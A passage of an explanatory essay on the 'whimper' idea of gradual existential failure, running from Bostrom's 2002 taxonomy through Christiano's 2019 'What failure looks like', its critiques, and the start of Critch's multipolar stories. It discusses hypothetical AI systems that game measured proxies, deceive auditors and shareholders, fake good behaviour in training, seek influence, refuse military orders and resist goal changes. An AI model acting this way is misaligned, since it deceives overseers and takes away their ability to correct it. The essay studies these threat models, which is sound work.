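# The "whimper" in stories of gradual AI failure: from Bostrom's 2002 category to gradual disempowerment

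## What Nick Bostrom meant by a whimper in 2002

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) used "whimper" to name one of four ways in which humanity could lose its future. In a whimper, an advanced civilization arises, then gradually drifts in a direction that nobody can reverse, until the things people now value have disappeared or survive only in traces. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used the word in 2019 for a story of slow failure involving AI systems, and Andrew Critch in 2021 and Jan Kulveit and co-authors in 2025 told related stories. Bostrom's category was wider than AI and included minds copied onto computers and races to colonize space. His argument for it relies more on evolution and economics than on faulty machines.

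Bostrom graded risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal, his word for harm that destroys its targets or cripples them for good. An existential risk is global and terminal, which means the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By the second half of that definition, a catastrophe that kills no one can be existential if recovery is impossible. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but would count as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

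Bostrom argued that people cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, as they did with epidemics and car accidents, because the first mistake would be final. He added that protection against these risks is a global public good, which markets tend to undersupply because everyone benefits whether or not they pay.

### The four categories

Bostrom took the names of his four categories from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" (1925), in which the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper", and from *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks*, a 1995 book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. He gave each word a new meaning.

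| Category | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | Someone releases self-replicating nanorobots that eat the biosphere |
| Crunch | Human life goes on in some form, but humanity never reaches posthumanity | A world government, kept stable by surveillance or mind control, stops technological progress for good |
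| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable | A single mind running on a computer enhances itself, takes power and shapes the world to its own tastes |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization arises, then evolves gradually and irrevocably until what we value is gone or almost unrealized | Competition weeds out everyone who spends resources on anything except competing |

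Bostrom used "posthuman" to describe a society of technologically enhanced beings that present-day humans might become, with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives. A whimper therefore begins after apparent success, when humanity has survived the dangerous technologies and developed far beyond its present state. A shriek also happens in a posthuman world, but someone or something imposes its narrow outcome, whereas in a whimper a civilization loses its wide prospects over time.

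Bostrom listed resource depletion under crunches, even though it could take centuries, because it would keep humanity from reaching the posthuman stage. A slow failure is therefore not necessarily a whimper, which makes several of the later AI stories hard to place in his scheme.

The definition also depends on a judgment of value. Bostrom conceded that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. The same must hold for whimpers, which he defined by the loss of "the things we value". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves finds that writers still lack a clear and uniform account of which events count as existential catastrophes.

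### Two whimpers, one of them urgent

Even if everything goes well, the part of the universe that humanity could colonize appears to be finite, and its resources will eventually run out or decay. Bostrom did not count this as a whimper, because by then humanity could have realized a good part of its potential, and such an ending may be the best anyone can hope for. This exclusion is missing from popular retellings. Moore (2016), in a summary for the website Clearer Thinking, describes whimpers as collisions with long-term limits on expansion or on what it means to be human, and calls them the best case among existential threats.

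Apart from a catch-all category for the unforeseen, Bostrom thought two whimpers had significant probability. In one, evolution erodes humanity's potential or even its core values. In the other, a descendant civilization spread over many galaxies meets hostile aliens with better technology, who begin to conquer it. Bostrom counted the alien conquest as a whimper rather than a bang only because a civilization spread over such distances would take a very long time to destroy.

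He judged that only the evolutionary scenario should affect long-term strategy now. Humanity is very unlikely to meet aliens soon, and nobody alive can do anything about those it might meet later, so future generations can deal with them. The erosion of values might be just as slow, but near-term choices may make it inevitable. Once an evolutionary process or a colonization race has begun, stopping it could be difficult or impossible, so the only feasible protection may be to prevent it from starting. Bostrom wrote that this "evolution into oblivion", along with the dangers of nanotechnology, may require a coordinated global strategy even more than nuclear weapons do.

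### The evolutionary argument

Bostrom set out the case in an appendix of eleven short links, which he offered as a suggestive story and not as a proof.

Bostrom first argues that we can't take comfort from our evolutionary past, because it doesn't show that evolution tends upward. Evolution on Earth led from simple replicators to human beings, but anyone able to ask about this trend must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligent observers, however rare such planets are. Our history is a single case, and we would observe it even if the upward path had been a fluke.

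Humans are still evolving, but slowly, mainly because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years. Uploads (minds transferred from biological brains to computers) and machine intelligences would not have this limit. Given the hardware, they could copy themselves almost instantly. They could also foresee which traits would succeed and alter themselves to match before rivals displaced them. Selection that would take biological humans many millennia could happen quickly in such a population.

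Selection may not favor the activities people value, because those may not be the ones with the highest economic return in a posthuman world. Bostrom called agents who spend part of their resources on unproductive pursuits "hobbyists", and he argued that they would be at a disadvantage against agents who reinvest everything. He didn't think the fact that humans evolved to play counted against this. Play presumably survived because it was adaptive in the past, he argued, and nothing guarantees that the adaptive activities of the future will be ones we would regard as valuable, or that they will involve consciousness.

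Whether this ends in disaster depends on what "outcompeted" means. A type can be outcompeted relatively, when its share of all resources shrinks, or absolutely, when its own holdings dwindle until it dies out. The first can happen without the second. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 5 percent a year. One reinvests everything, while the hobbyists spend a tenth of their return on hobbies, so their wealth grows at 4.5 percent. After a thousand years the hobbyists own less than 1 percent of the total, but they are far richer than when they began.

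What happens to the hobbyists depends on how well property rights are enforced. If those rights were enforced almost perfectly over cosmic distances, which Bostrom thought would be hard, the hobbyists would lose only relative ground. In 2002 he left open whether that would be a whimper, since it depends on how much potential is wasted as types we do not value come to dominate. Without such enforcement, he feared the hobbyists would go extinct, because they would be less efficient than their competitors for the same niche.

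Bostrom's proposed remedy is to direct evolution, for instance by taxing the non-hobbyists until the hobbyist way of life can compete. One society cannot do this alone, because if it subsidizes its hobbyists while a neighbour puts everything into production, the neighbour eventually outcompetes it. So the only solution may be a world with a single independent agent at the highest level of organization, which Bostrom called a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence would qualify, and either could contain a great variety of independent groups.

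Bostrom concluded that an evolutionary whimper may follow if no singleton forms and the conditions of future competition do not favour the activities we find valuable. He did not estimate how likely either condition was. He put the total chance of existential disaster at 25 percent or more, as a subjective opinion, but did not say how much of that he assigned to whimpers.

### What the companion paper adds

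A fuller treatment, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), was circulating in draft by May 2001 and appeared as a book chapter three years later. In it, Bostrom calls the losing side "eudaemonic" agents, meaning those that keep consciousness and hobbyist interests, and describes two ways they might vanish.

In the scenario Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules. Competitive uploads then begin to outsource what they used to do themselves, first arithmetic, then language, and finally the management of their own lives. Those who prefer to keep these faculties are content but inefficient. The result could be a society that is richer and more complex than any before it, but in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom saw no fundamental moral difference between a mind on neurons and a mind on silicon. For him, the catastrophe would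 be that the surviving machines had no welfare of their own. The scenario requires that modules work well when recombined. If a mathematics module has to fit closely with a particular language module and a particular executive module, the most efficient unit might remain about the size of a human mind. Bostrom granted this possibility but saw no compelling reason to count on it.

In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, workers are conscious but have almost nothing that makes consciousness worth having. They experience endless repetitive labour aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

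According to the chapter, the present looks nothing like this because the economy has grown faster than the population, which has raised average incomes. Population growth has been limited because people want fewer children than they could have, and because children take years to mature. Uploads could remove both limits, and their population could double in days or less. Even colonizing space in every direction at the speed of light would add resources only at a rate proportional to t², where t is the elapsed time, while unchecked copying would increase the population exponentially. Population would eventually outgrow resources whatever the starting values, and incomes would fall back towards subsistence. Bostrom thinks the economist Malthus, who predicted that population growth would always cancel out gains in income, was unlucky in his timing, and that the two centuries since have not refuted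 him.

Bostrom took seriously the objection that art and humour might survive as signals, like a peacock's tail, which is useful because only a fit bird can grow one. But he had three doubts about it. Much natural display serves sexual selection, and uploads may reproduce without sex. Advanced agents might prove their qualities more efficiently through an auditor, as a borrower today shows bank statements rather than a Rolex. And some costly signals are worthless in themselves. He cites the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, at which chiefs competed by destroying large amounts of accumulated wealth.

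Bostrom gave three reasons why intervention might be needed even if, as an economist might object, people who value a eudaemonic life can pay for one. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might rob the others, by force or by lobbying governments for favourable laws. The original population's values might drift over the generations, with more people defecting in one direction than in the other. And the existence of flourishing beings in the far future is a public good, so a million people could all want it while each leaves the others to pay.

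Bostrom also thinks that preventing the competitors from arising would not work. Error-correcting codes could stop random mutation, but new character traits can also come from growth, learning and recombined modules, and only a completely static society could rule those out. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure for an advantage. The remaining option is to change which traits bring an advantage, and only a singleton could make that change last. If a single country taxes outsourcing, selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level", between countries. A country that expects to fall behind may even drop its eudaemonic policies before another overtakes it.

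The chapter is firmer than the appendix on relative decline. Bostrom now calls a steady fall in eudaemonic agents' share a disaster even if they keep their numbers and property forever, because the fitness-maximizers would use up matter and sunlight that could have served better purposes. Elsewhere he is more hopeful, because intelligent agents can form alliances, unlike plants and animals competing for a niche. If future minds could bind themselves permanently to a coalition, some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way onto the winning side and be safe from then on. But a coalition that had won permanently would itself be a kind of singleton, and he regards this as a wasteful and indirect way to get one.

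Bostrom claimed only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will go well, not that it will go badly. He also acknowledged that his remedy, a singleton, reduces some risks but raises others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. By his 2002 definitions, that would be a crunch or a shriek, which are other kinds of existential catastrophe.

### The race between the stars

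The other source for the evolutionary whimper is the economist Robin Hanson's (1998) working paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which models a wave of colonization spreading through space. Colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there, and then launch "seeds" towards further oases. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each belongs to whoever arrives first. Colonists differ in their values and are free to act on them. Hanson asked how colonists at the frontier must behave once this has gone on long enough.

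The core of the model is one ratio. Let R be the resources a colony has available for seeds, C the cost of launching each one, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. The expected number of surviving seeds per colony is then

G = R / (C × A).

If G were above 1 at the frontier, some colonists could give up a little of that surplus for speed, by leaving sooner or flying farther, and still sustain their numbers. They would pull ahead and become the new frontier. The process settles only when colonists are moving at the highest average speed compatible with G ≥ 1. At that point, on average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found another colony. The colonists at the leading edge now care about staying there, whatever the first colonists cared about. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire in the cosmic commons.

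For Bostrom, Hanson's model is a worked example of selection overriding values where property rights are hardest to enforce, among travellers moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom summarized it as a race in which the winners spend all they have on sending out further probes. But Hanson compares colonization to a fire that consumes the easy kindling, meaning resources that support rapid growth, and leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". His main interest was the astronomical puzzle of how such a wave could have passed our region long ago and left so much matter and starlight unused.

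The result depends on Hanson's assumptions, and the things he said he had not modelled include coordination between colonies, property rights and slower waves of colonists with different preferences. He later argued that how our descendants treat the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era (Hanson 2008). The result also depends on colonists making short hops and so passing through many generations, which gives selection time to act. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that if colonists instead travel very long distances in one go, there are few generations, and competitive pressure may lead to other strategies. It is also unclear how large an advantage pure expanders would have over colonists who also stop to live well, a question that Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) discussed.

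### Where AI stood in the scheme

Bostrom did not give AI its own category in 2002. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence under bangs. Its makers mistake a subgoal for the ultimate goal and ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He listed two other scenarios under shrieks: a flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals, and a small group that uses the first superintelligence to rule the world. He assigned an extremely small probability to the war familiar from films, between humans and robots of roughly human ability.

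Machine intelligences play a different role in the whimper, as the population in which selection acts quickly. The argument does not depend on any of them having a programming error. Bostrom also included superintelligence among the remedies, as one form a singleton might take. He thought it desirable to develop superintelligence early because it could help with the other risks.

Bostrom himself was not always sure where one category ended and another began. In a footnote to his discussion of crunches, he doubts whether a badly programmed superintelligence that held humanity back indefinitely "could count as a whimper", though the footnote's placement suggests that he meant "crunch". He doubts it because the superintelligence would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself; otherwise the outcome would be a shriek.

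### The new classes of 2013

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) dropped the four names from 2002 and offered an improved classification based on "technological maturity", a state in which civilization has come close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity may die out before reaching maturity (human extinction) or survive without ever reaching it (permanent stagnation). It may also reach maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed (flawed realization), or reach it with good prospects that later developments ruin (subsequent ruination).

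In Bostrom's later classification, extinction roughly replaces the bang and stagnation roughly replaces the crunch, but no single class replaces the whimper. Most of its content moved into flawed realization, along with the old shrieks. Bostrom put the wealthy civilization of machines without consciousness in that class, as well as the good start that decays because humanity splits into competing factions. Hanson's colonization race is one way that decay could happen. The alien conquest would now fit best under subsequent ruination, a class that he thought needs no attention today beyond making sure that humanity reaches maturity in good order. Speed, which had separated a whimper from a bang, no longer distinguishes any of the classes.

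The *Existential risk* entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, a reference for people who work on AI alignment, still uses the old vocabulary. It sorts risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and lists unfriendly AI under bangs.

### Terms from the AI debate

The AI stories of 2019 and after use a handful of terms that the 2002 paper did without.

An AI system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its user or owner wants. It may still fail because it lacks the ability or misunderstands. When one system serves one person or organization, writers also call this single-single alignment.

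A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. For example, a police force that wants less crime may track reported crime, which can fall either because there is less crime or because victims have stopped reporting it.

*Takeoff speed* is the pace at which AI goes from roughly human ability to abilities far beyond it. People usually call a takeoff of days or months fast and one of years or decades slow, though there is no agreed boundary. In one of Bostrom's shrieks, the owners of the first superintelligence come to rule the world. This assumes a fast takeoff, which leaves no time for anyone else to catch up.

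A *unipolar* world has one dominant actor with powerful AI, and a *multipolar* world has several. A singleton is the extreme unipolar case, in which the one actor can also keep any rival from emerging. The evolutionary whimper can happen only in a multipolar world, because having hobbies is a competitive disadvantage only when there are rivals.

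## Paul Christiano's 2019 story of getting what we measure

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, posted the essay *What failure looks like* to the forum LessWrong. He argued that failure would probably look different from the usual image of an AI catastrophe, which he described as a single powerful and malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity.

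In Part I of Christiano's story, machine learning makes society much better at achieving whatever it can measure, and people slowly lose the ability to steer it. He called this "going out with a whimper", without mentioning Bostrom or Eliot. In Part II, AI systems that tend to expand their own influence cause a sudden breakdown, which he called "going out with a bang". He thought these would be the most important problems if nobody solves intent alignment, and said none of his concerns were new.

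Christiano assumed a fairly slow takeoff, in which many organizations use AI before any one system becomes overwhelmingly powerful. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected something closer to the usual image of AI catastrophe, with the same basic problems arising inside one AI lab instead of across the world. Unlike Bostrom's whimper, Part I of his story begins with companies, police forces and legislatures much like today's.

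### Why measurable goals win

Suppose campaigners want Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many messages and see which ones work, or they can build a model that predicts Bob's behavior and search for the action most likely to win his vote. Both methods suit any goal that is easy to measure over a short period. If the campaigners instead want to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, the answer depends on whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. Trial and error can't do this, because no quick result shows whether an attempt succeeded. The campaigners have to understand what they are doing and why it should help.

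Christiano gave several similar examples. It is easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, easier to raise people's reported life satisfaction than to help them live well, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

Institutions already favor the easier goal in each pair. Machine learning would widen the gap because it can try many more strategies and search through far more possible actions than people can. In the comments under Christiano's post, Tobias Baumann asked why powerful AI should make this existing human problem worse, since a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that "machine learning" largely refers to methods that try many things and do more of what works, or that pick whichever option they predict will work. He granted that AI need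 not always have this bias, but he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong.

The argument therefore depends on AI speeding up progress towards measurable goals much more than towards the other kind, even if it helps with both. Christiano later explained that he wasn't assuming more intense competition than today's. Firms, governments and people already pursue a mixture of goals, and those with measurable goals would succeed more often and come to control a growing share of resources.

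At present, people help steer society by thinking and talking about the future they want. In Part I, this kind of reasoning gradually becomes weaker relative to reasoning improved by trial and error, until powerful optimization for simple targets determines society's direction.

### How a police force goes wrong

One of Christiano's examples is law enforcement, where the proxies include the number of complaints and how safe people say they feel. At first the proxies are useful, because the easiest way to improve them is often to prevent crime. As the systems running the police get better, they start to improve the proxies by hiding information about police failures, suppressing complaints and giving people a false sense of security, and eventually by manipulating and coercing citizens.

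Police forces have done some of this without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, cites CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. Clarke says it made cities much safer at first, but officers later underreported crime and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 percent. Clarke took these claims from a podcast. They describe a measure becoming a worse guide to what it was meant to track, but even a 40 percent fall in crime would be large, so it isn't clear that the city was worse off overall.

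People can repair a bad proxy once they notice the problem. Donald Hobson, a commenter on Christiano's post, imagined an AI that reduces reported crime by making crime report forms longer. People would quickly see what it was doing and correct it, and the AI would go through many corrections before it found a trick that nobody noticed. Hobson thought these failures, and the mistrust they caused, would slow the spread of such systems.

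Christiano also expected repairs to work for a while, as people improved the proxies and added rules against manipulation and abuse. But as the systems grew more complex, the repairs would become too hard for human reasoning, and people would leave them to trial and error too. For instance, a city might use a second AI to audit the one that runs its police. Someone would still have to choose the auditor by a measurable test, such as how well its reports satisfy reviewers, and the auditor could pass by writing reassuring reports. Eventually, Christiano wrote, "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" would oppose large-scale attempts at reform.

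Normally, voters, legislators and owners would step in when an institution fails, but in Part I the same failure affects them too. Companies that once profited by serving customers come to profit through manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Shareholders grow richer, but when they try to use their money to change the world, their advisers deceive them into thinking they have succeeded. Legislation becomes better at seeming to solve problems, partly by making it harder for the public to see those problems.

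One commenter, Jan Kulveit, who later co-authored the gradual disempowerment thesis, saw some room for optimism. He suggested that human values might be a complex combination of easily measured goals and detailed models of the world. If so, a set of proxies with the right structure could represent what people care about, though he thought it might stop doing so as systems grew more powerful.

### No agreed moment of failure

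Christiano thought there might be no "discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Much of the public would have a vague sense of trouble and might support populist reforms, but these would generally be badly aimed. Some states might slow down, but would then fall behind economically and militarily.

Educated elites would disagree about whether there was a problem, because people really would be getting richer for a while. In the short term, the loss of control would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying against the public interest. People could reasonably argue that the long-term aims of AI systems were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Official figures would not resolve the disagreement, since the systems would be optimizing for the appearance of prosperity, among other things.

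The gradualness also makes the story hard to test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in the comments whether Christiano was describing a future catastrophe or current events. But in December 2019 a pseudonymous critic on LessWrong argued that if the problem should appear well before AI reaches human level, some sign of it should already be visible, and he saw none.

The critic's other evidence was a story about George Dantzig, who invented an efficient method for solving linear optimization problems in the late 1940s and then used it to plan his diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he went back to common sense. The critic argued that people usually apply a new method too widely, then notice where it fails and stop, with little harm done.

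One reader answered that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which he was free to ignore, while the systems in Part I act with some autonomy and make subtler mistakes. Another thought the story applied only once AI was responsible for more than about 90 percent of the economy, a situation with no real precedent. If so, the lack of visible harm in 2019 is weak evidence against Christiano, and his supporters can't expect much direct evidence for his story.

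### How bad the end state is

Part I ends with people spreading through the stars, by which time today's human values are "just one of many forces in the world", and not a very strong one. Christiano did not say that anyone dies or describe life for those who survive, and his readers imagined very different outcomes.

Clarke listed four possibilities. Humans might slowly go extinct, as insects do in a human-dominated world. They might live on without disease or old age, but also without freedom or understanding, spending their time in addictive and unrewarding virtual realities. They might be better off than today but able to use only 1 percent of the resources humanity could have reached. Or they might correct the proxies along the way until the proxies captured much of what we value, and lead fairly worthwhile lives. Clarke thought Christiano had the third in mind but could not see why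 it was the most likely.

Other readers also disagreed about how well people live in Part I. One participant in the 2019 discussion pictured everyone then alive leading a great life while more than 99 percent of the future's potential value was lost. He had mentioned this reading to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them had understood Part I that way. Ben Pace's 2020 summary of the essay and its comments described people who are miserable while every available measure shows them to be happy.

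Hobson, commenting on Clarke's post, doubted that any outcome with flourishing humans would last, because almost any simple goal leads to something inhuman if a system pursues it hard enough. A law enforcement AI might begin with education and cleaning up lead pollution and end by rewiring people's brains to make them perfectly obedient.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that people would end up worse off. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he treated Part I as a case of what economists call agency failure. An agent is someone paid to act for another person, the principal. Because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can earn something extra, known as agency rents, and the principal gets less of what they want. Hanson expected these losses to grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If AI systems do twice as much for us, we may lose twice as much to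 agency problems, but we are still better off.

Hanson knew of nothing in the large academic literature on agency that would support a prediction of catastrophe. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in a sense infinitely smart, yet they still find modest losses. He compared humanity to a twelve-year-old king or queen who must hire people to run the kingdom, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers to choose from.

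Hanson was answering the claim that agency problems will make people poorer or worse off in absolute terms. He mentioned separately that AI systems might earn more than humans and eventually control most capital, but said this was not Christiano's fear. Yet Christiano wrote elsewhere that AI would probably still increase people's absolute wealth, and that the problem is their shrinking share of influence over the future. This is close to the concern Hanson set aside, and resembles the position of Bostrom's hobbyists, who grow richer while others acquire nearly everything. This version of Part I may hardly be a disaster for anyone who cares mainly about the welfare of people alive at the time, but it is an enormous one for those who count what humanity could have done with the rest of the universe.

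### How the whimper can end in a bang

Part II begins with what Christiano called influence-seeking patterns, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such patterns tend to gain influence and can dominate a large system unless something suppresses them. Developers might create them by accident, because training tests many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. In a later comment, Christiano gave the example of a capable system that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that scoring well now will help it get paperclips later, so training would favor it.

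He did not know how often this would happen. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target. But training changes systems gradually, and it might produce one that roughly does the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to fake good behavior. If influence-seekers did emerge, they would be hard to remove, because giving more power to systems that seem well behaved rewards the appearance of good behavior. The same pressure would apply to any AI systems used to check the others.

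Early on, these systems would gain influence by being useful and looking harmless, so society would look much as it does in Part I. Some would fail dramatically, as when an automated company disappears with its money. The danger would come when society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate, because they would care more about who holds power after the collapse. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could start a chain of failures, with each breakdown disrupting other systems.

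The change could also be bloodless. Military leaders might give an order and find that the automated forces do not carry it out. Any response would rely on other automated systems with the same problem.

The slow failure makes the sudden one possible because people come to depend more on systems they no longer understand. Christiano saw no clear line between a system whose proxy has completely broken down and one that no longer pursues the proxy at all.

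The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the final step. He argued that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a collapse, and so would have reason to police one another. He added that every world leader could in principle launch a coup at the same moment, but that this is unlikely unless they can coordinate. The programmer Wei Dai replied that tight coordination might not be necessary, since many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period of the early twentieth century. When Ngo reread the essay about a year later, he found this part too vague for him to determine which failures would be irrecoverable, and he lowered his confidence in the scenario.

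### The missing robot armies

The first big dispute was about whether Christiano had made the future sound too peaceful. Carl Shulman, who researches AI risk, thought the essay would systematically mislead readers into imagining that no robot armies seize control of the world. He cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews that described the first scenario as one of human irrelevance. Matthews had also taken "influence" to mean skill at persuading people, when Christiano meant power in general, including control of the military.

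Christiano agreed that Vox had misunderstood the word and that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II. In Part I, though, he did not expect them soon. He thought developers could probably build AI systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to take actions whose predicted results look acceptable to people on video. Even after things had gone wrong, the videos would look fine, and the real problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to grasp. Shulman reminded Christiano that he had written about systems that tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that he was describing the most likely way for people to fail. He expected them to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they did fail, he expected them to have solved enough of it to prevent the most obvious disasters for a long time.

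He conceded that "Part I is misleading" in one respect. It describes the last period in which people could still have changed the outcome, and from the outside that period could be very short. He expected change to accelerate so much that a robot takeover might follow a year or so after things went off track. He thought his sentence about spreading through the stars was the most misleading, because it suggests a long and gentle decline.

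Christiano's whimper could therefore be faster than Bostrom's, which could last for ages. Control slips away gradually, through many small steps, but all of them might fit into a few years. He focused on this stage because he thought everything that mattered would be decided during it, and because people who imagine killer robots tend to underestimate the problem. They look for a goal that will keep an AI from killing everyone, which he considered the easy part of the problem.

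Dai also objected that no single story could capture most of the risk. AI might drive people insane through propaganda, for instance, or groups of humans might use it to build terrible utopias across the universe. Christiano classed these as separate problems that could arise even with intent alignment. Dai thought the propaganda case looked like an extreme example of getting what we measure, and worried that a vivid story would make readers forget the other dangers.

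### Why people might not change course

Shulman also doubted that a society could stay in the condition Part I describes. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation. If they had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly everything. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah similarly thought the problem in Part I might be solved by default, because people could use AI to improve their own reasoning.

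Another commenter, SoerenMind, objected that systems that pursue the wrong target may also do so when asked to solve alignment. They could help if people could check their solutions, but if people could check such work, supervising AI would have been fairly easy from the start.

Clarke, who wrote his post largely during a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to explain what would keep people from correcting the mistake. He proposed five mechanisms:

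- Short-term incentives: a police chief who stops using a flawed predictive system may see reported crime rise and damage their own career.
- Regulatory capture: people who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them.
- Genuine ambiguity: the numbers look good, while critics have only a vague sense that something is wrong.
- Dependency: society can no longer function without the systems, and people have stopped learning the skills they would need to replace them.
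- Opposition: the systems themselves work against attempts to take back control, by manipulating people or by resisting changes to their goals.

The first three mostly cause delay. Clarke used the last two to explain how the loss could become permanent, and Shah agreed that these were the most important. To illustrate dependency, Clarke asked what would happen if research showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid and would attack the research, but would be unlikely to give up electricity.

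His closest historical parallel was the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. They traded land for guns and tools, partly because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, and at first the trade made them richer. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30 percent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war, and by 1872 they had much control over the country's future.

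The parallel shows how a group can lose control of its future through a series of choices that each seemed sensible. But the British had their own aims and fought for them, so the case is better evidence about rival agents than about badly chosen measurements. Clarke called his precedents far from decisive and left for future work the search for cases in which the same mechanisms did not lead to lock-in.

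### Bad proxies or misaligned agents?

In January 2021 Ngo published a longer critique. He had understood Part I to be about narrow AI, meaning systems trained for specific tasks that don't plan or act towards broad goals of their own. He doubted that such systems could do what Christiano described. A narrow policing system, for example, would have to stop independent surveys from revealing the true crime rate. To keep deceiving determined and creative people, it would need to reason about as generally as a human does. The danger would then be the familiar one of a misaligned agent. An AI that general might also be able to learn the vaguer goals that people really want it to pursue.

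Christiano replied that he had never meant to say the systems were narrow or lacked agency, and that they could understand the world very well. The trial and error in Part I is mostly on the human side, because developers who don't understand how a system works have to choose it by the results they can measure. He was unsure whether an AI would end up pursuing the measured target or some unrelated goal that arose in training, and he thought it made little difference. Broadly, Part I covers cases where people get what they measured and Part II covers cases where they don't, and he expected reality to be a mixture. Ngo then stopped fully endorsing that section of his critique, and Pace's summary now includes a correction with the same point about the systems in Part I.

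Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about what AI systems learn from training. Suppose developers reward a system when people approve of how it carried out instructions. It could learn to follow the instructions, or to do whatever people will rate highly. Both lead to the same behavior until the system can fool its raters. Ngo thought learning to follow instructions was more natural, because for most of its training the system would be bad at fooling anyone. He also expected society to study deployed systems far more thoroughly than developers can check each training example, perhaps with whole academic disciplines. Christiano put more weight on systems learning to seek high ratings. He stressed that both kinds of system could look good even over long periods, so people might never be able to tell from the results which kind they had.

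Part I therefore needs misaligned AI, at least in the sense of intent alignment. A capable system that pursues a low number of complaints when its users want less crime is not trying to do what they want. Unlike the systems in Part II, it need not have sought power from the beginning. A bad proxy is enough to explain how society starts to drift, but it is harder to explain why nobody can reverse the drift unless the systems also protect their position. Christiano later said that he considers the catastrophic versions of getting what you measure a subset or framing of misaligned power-seeking, and that power-seeking is the main way the problem becomes permanent. Clarke's very short summary of the essay begins with the words "Many agentic AI systems".

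Christiano gave a similar account in December 2021, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. He compared misaligned AI to bad employees, except that there might be ten of them for every human, doing almost all the important thinking. People would find it hard to take the work back because nobody else could do it as efficiently, and because the systems could stop them. He still expected, by default, that the world would "gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never lead to anything, and who can't work out whom to hold responsible. He expected this quiet version mainly because he didn't think people would push back very hard. If they did, the same systems might respond with violence.

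All of this concerns AI systems that fail to do what their users want. In a footnote, Clarke worried that Part I could happen even if someone solved that problem, but he left the possibility for another time.

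## Andrew Critch's 2021 account of processes that no single agent drives

Two years after Christiano's essay, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published a set of stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person, company or machine causing it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) worried that researchers concerned with extinction were giving too little technical attention to the pressures that act on many AI systems at once. His title recalls Christiano's, but he did not use the word "whimper". He was also much more explicit about the ending, since in most of his stories everyone dies after a period of growing wealth.

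Several readers, including Christiano, objected that the AI systems in these stories must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. Critch thought the stories could come true even if each system served its owner fairly well.

### A walk to a restaurant

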